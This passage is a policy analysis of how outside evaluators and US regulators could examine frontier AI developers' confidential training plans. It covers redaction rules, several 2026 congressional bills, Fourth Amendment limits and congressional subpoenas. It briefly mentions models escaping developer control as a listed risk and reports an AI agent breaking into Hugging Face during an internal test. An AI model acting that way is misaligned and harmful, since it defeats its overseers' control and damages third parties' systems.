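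Redaction needs the tightest rules, because every published finding passes through it. Three terms in the existing agreements would suit plans well: the company can remove only defined categories of information, it cannot remove a finding for being unfavorable, and the evaluator can report how the cuts affect its conclusions. In its review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's redactions by set criteria, including how wide they were and whether METR agreed with the company's reasons. For roadmaps, the evaluator should also be free to publish an unredacted yes or no on whether the plans support the company's forecast, since that would give a rival almost no information.

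A ban on passing plans to rivals would cover the evaluator's staff as well as its files. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between industry and audit work. For a roadmap, the period should last about as long as the plans stay current, so an evaluator who had read an 18-month plan would wait 18 months before joining a competitor. That is a lot to ask of a researcher whom several laboratories want to hire, so the evaluator's employer may have to pay people for the wait.

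The developer should also be able to refuse particular requests, provided the refusal has consequences. The evaluator would name the commitment it is checking and the plan it wants to see. If the developer refused, the evaluator would publish that it could not verify the commitment. At present, a developer embarrassed by such a disclosure can end the arrangement.

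## The bills before Congress, June to December 2026

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier developers, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. None had become law. Each would let outsiders examine a developer's confidential records, but only one would give them a strong reason to ask about models the developer hasn't trained yet.

The oldest proposal, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that overrode state AI laws, and news of Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded Trahan. They introduced the act in July. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

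On the same day, three other House members, including one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

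Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find a common structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Anthropic's draft relies more on private evaluators and the courts.

| Proposal | Who examines the company | Closest it comes to plans | How officials could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
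|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organizations that Commerce licenses | Assessors see what is "reasonably necessary" to judge the company's safeguards | Commerce issues an emergency order | The July bill overrides some; the November revision keeps them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before releasing a model | The regulator withholds approval | Keeps them |
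| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Limits on growth in capabilities or development inputs | The Commerce Secretary blocks a release or issues an emergency order | Keeps them |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that register with Commerce | Developers publish safety plans | Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington | Overrides some |

### What assessors could read under the FRONTIER Act

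The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, covers a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also indicates, so a developer couldn't avoid the law by splitting a project into stages. But a company that only intends to train its first such model would have no obligations under it yet.

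Covered developers would have to publish reports on the models they release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and join a federal register that lists owners, offices and contacts. These sections do not require notice of a planned training run, which Commerce's abandoned 2024 rule would have required.

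The bill comes closest to reaching confidential plans in its rules for the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed assessor to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate, and give the assessor the unredacted records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for that work. Illinois uses nearly the same words for its auditors, but they check only whether a company is following the law and its own framework, while the federal assessor would also decide whether the framework is good enough.

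That judgment has to take future models into account. The assessor would report at least every six months and would have seven days to send a correction after deciding that an earlier finding no longer held. If it found the safeguards adequate in January and a much larger model finished training in April, its finding could be out of date before the next report. A list of the training runs due to finish in the next six months should therefore count as reasonably necessary, but a product roadmap for 2029 should not.

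Federal officials could then obtain the same papers. The developer and the assessor would have to give Commerce and the attorney general the unredacted report "and supporting materials upon request". A compute plan that an assessor relied on would probably count as supporting material. The assessor could ask only for what its work required, but the clause on officials' requests has no such limit and does not require them to state a purpose. This is the bill's weakest protection for confidential plans, and Congress could fix it by requiring officials to say which duty they are checking.

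The protection against leaks also has gaps. Assessment reports and supporting materials would be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act. But state attorneys general could also choose to receive the assessment reports, and the exemption would not apply under state public-records laws. It is unclear how much of the reports they would see, because one provision would send them redacted copies while another would let them receive "reports". Summaries of the risks from models used in-house would go only to federal staff with a specific need to know. The new exemption does not mention these summaries, so their protection would depend on the Act's older exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

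A developer that refused an assessor's request could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The attorney general would have to sue to collect, so the company would get a hearing, but the penalty would keep growing in the meantime. Even so, the penalty is small compared with a large developer's spending. At Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2026 budget, $1 million pays for about ten minutes of the company's computing.

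Commerce's emergency power is stronger. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or in-house use of a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with an expedited hearing. A plan alone could hardly justify an order, because a model that no one has begun to train poses no imminent danger.

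Frameworks and yearly audits would start one year after the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for assessors, and the continuous assessments would start a year after it licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. The largest developers might therefore have no assessor for 18 months or longer.

Trahan's November revision still relies on independent organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The main change for the states is that their stronger laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted on November 26 that only a summary of the revision had been released, not the bill text.

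### Why limits on growth require access to plans

The SAFE AI Act draft goes further than the others because it deals with the speed of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on what they put into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research and development.

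Officials could not sensibly set such a limit from past records. Suppose they capped a developer's training compute for 2028 at 5 × 10^26 operations. If the developer had planned to use 4 × 10^26, the cap would change nothing. If it had planned to use 2 × 10^27, the cap would cut its planned training by three-quarters. Officials could learn which case applied from the developer's compute plan, but not from its 2027 logs.

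Checking the limit raises a similar problem. Suppose the developer has used 3 × 10^26 operations by August 4, when it starts the 90-day run from the earlier examples, which needs another 2.7 × 10^26. An inspector who reads only the logs on September 30 finds a total of about 4.7 × 10^26 and no breach. The developer passes the limit on October 9, with more than three weeks of training left. Officials must then either allow the breach or stop the run before it finishes. An inspector who had seen the plan in July could have asked the developer to shorten the run or move it into the next year.

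The only way to enforce a limit on capabilities beforehand is to compare it with the developer's forecast, which depends on planned runs and expected gains in training methods. A company learns how capable a model is only after much of the training, and by then the model exists and someone could steal it. Records of past use could be enough to enforce a limit on computing, much as governments enforce fishing quotas from records of what boats have landed and deduct any excess from next year's quota. Officials would have to accept that a developer might exceed the limit and make up for it later.

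The draft would also make developers state some of their intentions directly. A company that has to specify its own bound on next year's growth would be telling officials roughly how fast it intends to grow. Officials would still need the plan to check whether the bound was too high for the company ever to reach.

Other ways of slowing development would require companies to disclose less. On November 30 Amodei proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An evaluator could check whether the company had waited from logs showing when the model was finished and who used it for research. Amodei also proposed risk assessments before training, which would require the company to tell someone that a training run was coming.

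In the same announcement, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. To verify the delay, outsiders would need both the actual start date and the originally planned one, from a plan Anthropic wrote before it had any reason to exaggerate.

An evaluator enforcing a growth limit would need the dates and sizes of planned runs, the expected scores, and the total compute planned for each kind of work. The human oversight requirement mostly concerns present practice, so records of who approved changes to the training process would be enough to check compliance.

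The draft's timetable is a serious weakness. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators would start work around July 2028. Some developers would already be buying capacity for the first models those evaluators saw when the law passed, because developers order chips so far in advance.

### Anthropic's access clause and the Fourth Amendment

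Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that large developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and tell Commerce within 72 hours about any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

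Many safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

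Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI viewed the draft more favorably, calling it "pretty reasonable" in comments collected by Zvi Mowshowitz. Bullock preferred its rules on auditors' access to those in the FRONTIER Act, partly because auditors would work on a continuing basis. But Bullock thought the access provision was underdeveloped and had Fourth Amendment problems. Bullock did not explain those problems there, but the inspection cases suggest what they are.

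Using private evaluators would not protect the clause from the Fourth Amendment, even though the Amendment restrains only the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that private railroads gave their workers under federal rules, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted to share the results. Anthropic's evaluators would similarly enter because a federal law required it, and would pass some of what they found to Commerce.

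Continuous access is also hard to reconcile with court limits on searches. Under *Patel*, most businesses must have a chance for neutral review before officials punish them for refusing an inspection. An evaluator with an employee's access reads documents every day without making a formal request that the company could challenge in court. Supporters could cite *Burger*'s exception for closely regulated industries, but frontier AI has little of the regulatory history that exception requires.

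A sound clause would tie the evaluator's access to specific duties in the same law. To cover plans, it could expressly include the start date, expected size and scheduled safety tests of every training run above 10^26 operations that the company plans to begin in the next six months, along with the compute plan's totals. A judge would then not have to guess whether Congress meant general words such as "all information" to include a roadmap, a kind of guess Holmes refused to make in *American Tobacco*.

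The company would also need to be able to take a disputed request to a judge or an independent hearing officer, who would have to rule within a few days. Penalties would start only if the company lost and still refused. The July FRONTIER text is vulnerable on this point because its daily penalties can start as soon as a developer refuses. To stop a developer from altering a document before the ruling, the law could require it to deposit a digital fingerprint of the file on the day it objects.

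Congress itself should set the limits on physical presence, such as how many evaluators a company must admit and which offices and systems they can enter, because the courts have wanted someone other than the inspector to make those decisions. The clause should also restrict what officials can do with the findings. A judge is more likely to accept the access as safety regulation if evaluators report failures to the safety regulator than if prosecutors can search their notes for evidence of other offenses.

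The MONITOR Act offers a different legal basis for access to developers' records. If a developer needs approval before releasing a model, the law can make access a condition of that approval, much as banks accept examiners as a condition of their charters. This argument is strong for records about a model the company wants to release, but weaker for records about one it plans to keep in-house, because the company would not be seeking approval.

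### Should reporting come first?

In an April 2026 essay, Bullock and Christoph Winter argued that Congress should require reporting before it imposes heavier rules. There is a good practical case for this order, because a regulator that has never read a training plan will struggle to write rules about one. From two years of quarterly notices, officials would learn how often developers' forecasts are wrong and by how much, which they would need to know to set a fair growth limit. A mistaken reporting rule is also easier to correct than a mistaken ban.

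Some current proposals come close to this approach. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the testing center to track how well AI systems carry out AI research on their own, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, combines incident reports with a power to order shutdowns, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, in an attack that began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

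The strongest objection is that reports don't make anyone act on a danger. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organizations said that voluntary openness by developers would not be enough without binding federal standards (ARI 2026). Passing two laws in sequence could also take years, and if developers' forecasts of fast-improving AI are even roughly right, the second could come too late for the models it was meant to govern.

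Congress could answer part of this objection by putting both steps in one law, with notices due within a few months and standards later. The SAFE AI Act draft nearly reverses this order. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Unless the reporting duties are among the exceptions, officials could stop a model well before they received regular information about it.

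People who fear abuse by the executive have more reason to accept reporting than emergency powers. Bullock conceded that someone who distrusted the executive branch might reasonably want to weaken the emergency and rulemaking powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse those most easily. After the June export directive, Anthropic understandably wants Commerce to have to go through a judge. Reporting can still be abused, so a duty to report plans would need the limits on use described above even if it gave officials no power to block anything.

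Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that conflicting state rules could weigh heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations, and reports like those in Commerce's 2024 draft rule would cost large developers little. Audits would cost them more, as would responding to regulators who misunderstood what they had read.

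The dispute over preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, also affects regulators' access to developers' plans. Representative Scott Peters defended the July bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. No state now requires notice of a planned run, so the bill would not remove any existing requirement. But it would prevent New York's new AI office from trying to require such notice, and it would not create a federal requirement instead. Trahan's revision would still let the office try.

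### The votes, the veto and subpoenas

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects an override to be hard without weakening the bill, but thinks some narrower measures could win large majorities, including mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

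Congressional committees can demand documents without the president's signature, and Senator Ed Markey suggested on election night that the new majority would issue many subpoenas. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress can compel testimony to help it legislate, even from a private banker, but each demand needs a valid legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court threw out the contempt conviction of a union organizer who refused to identify former Communists, because the committee had not made clear what its questions were for. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Court repeated that Congress cannot use subpoenas to enforce the law, and set stricter conditions for subpoenaing a president's personal papers. With several AI bills pending, a committee could easily justify asking developers which large runs they plan. It would have more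 trouble justifying a demand for every strategy paper, although courts rarely second-guess a plausible purpose. The laws that make agency officials protect trade secrets generally do not bind members of Congress, so a roadmap would be less safe with a committee than with the Commerce Department. A company that refused could face a contempt vote, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. If the department declined, the committee would probably have to sue, and the training run could be over before a judge ruled.
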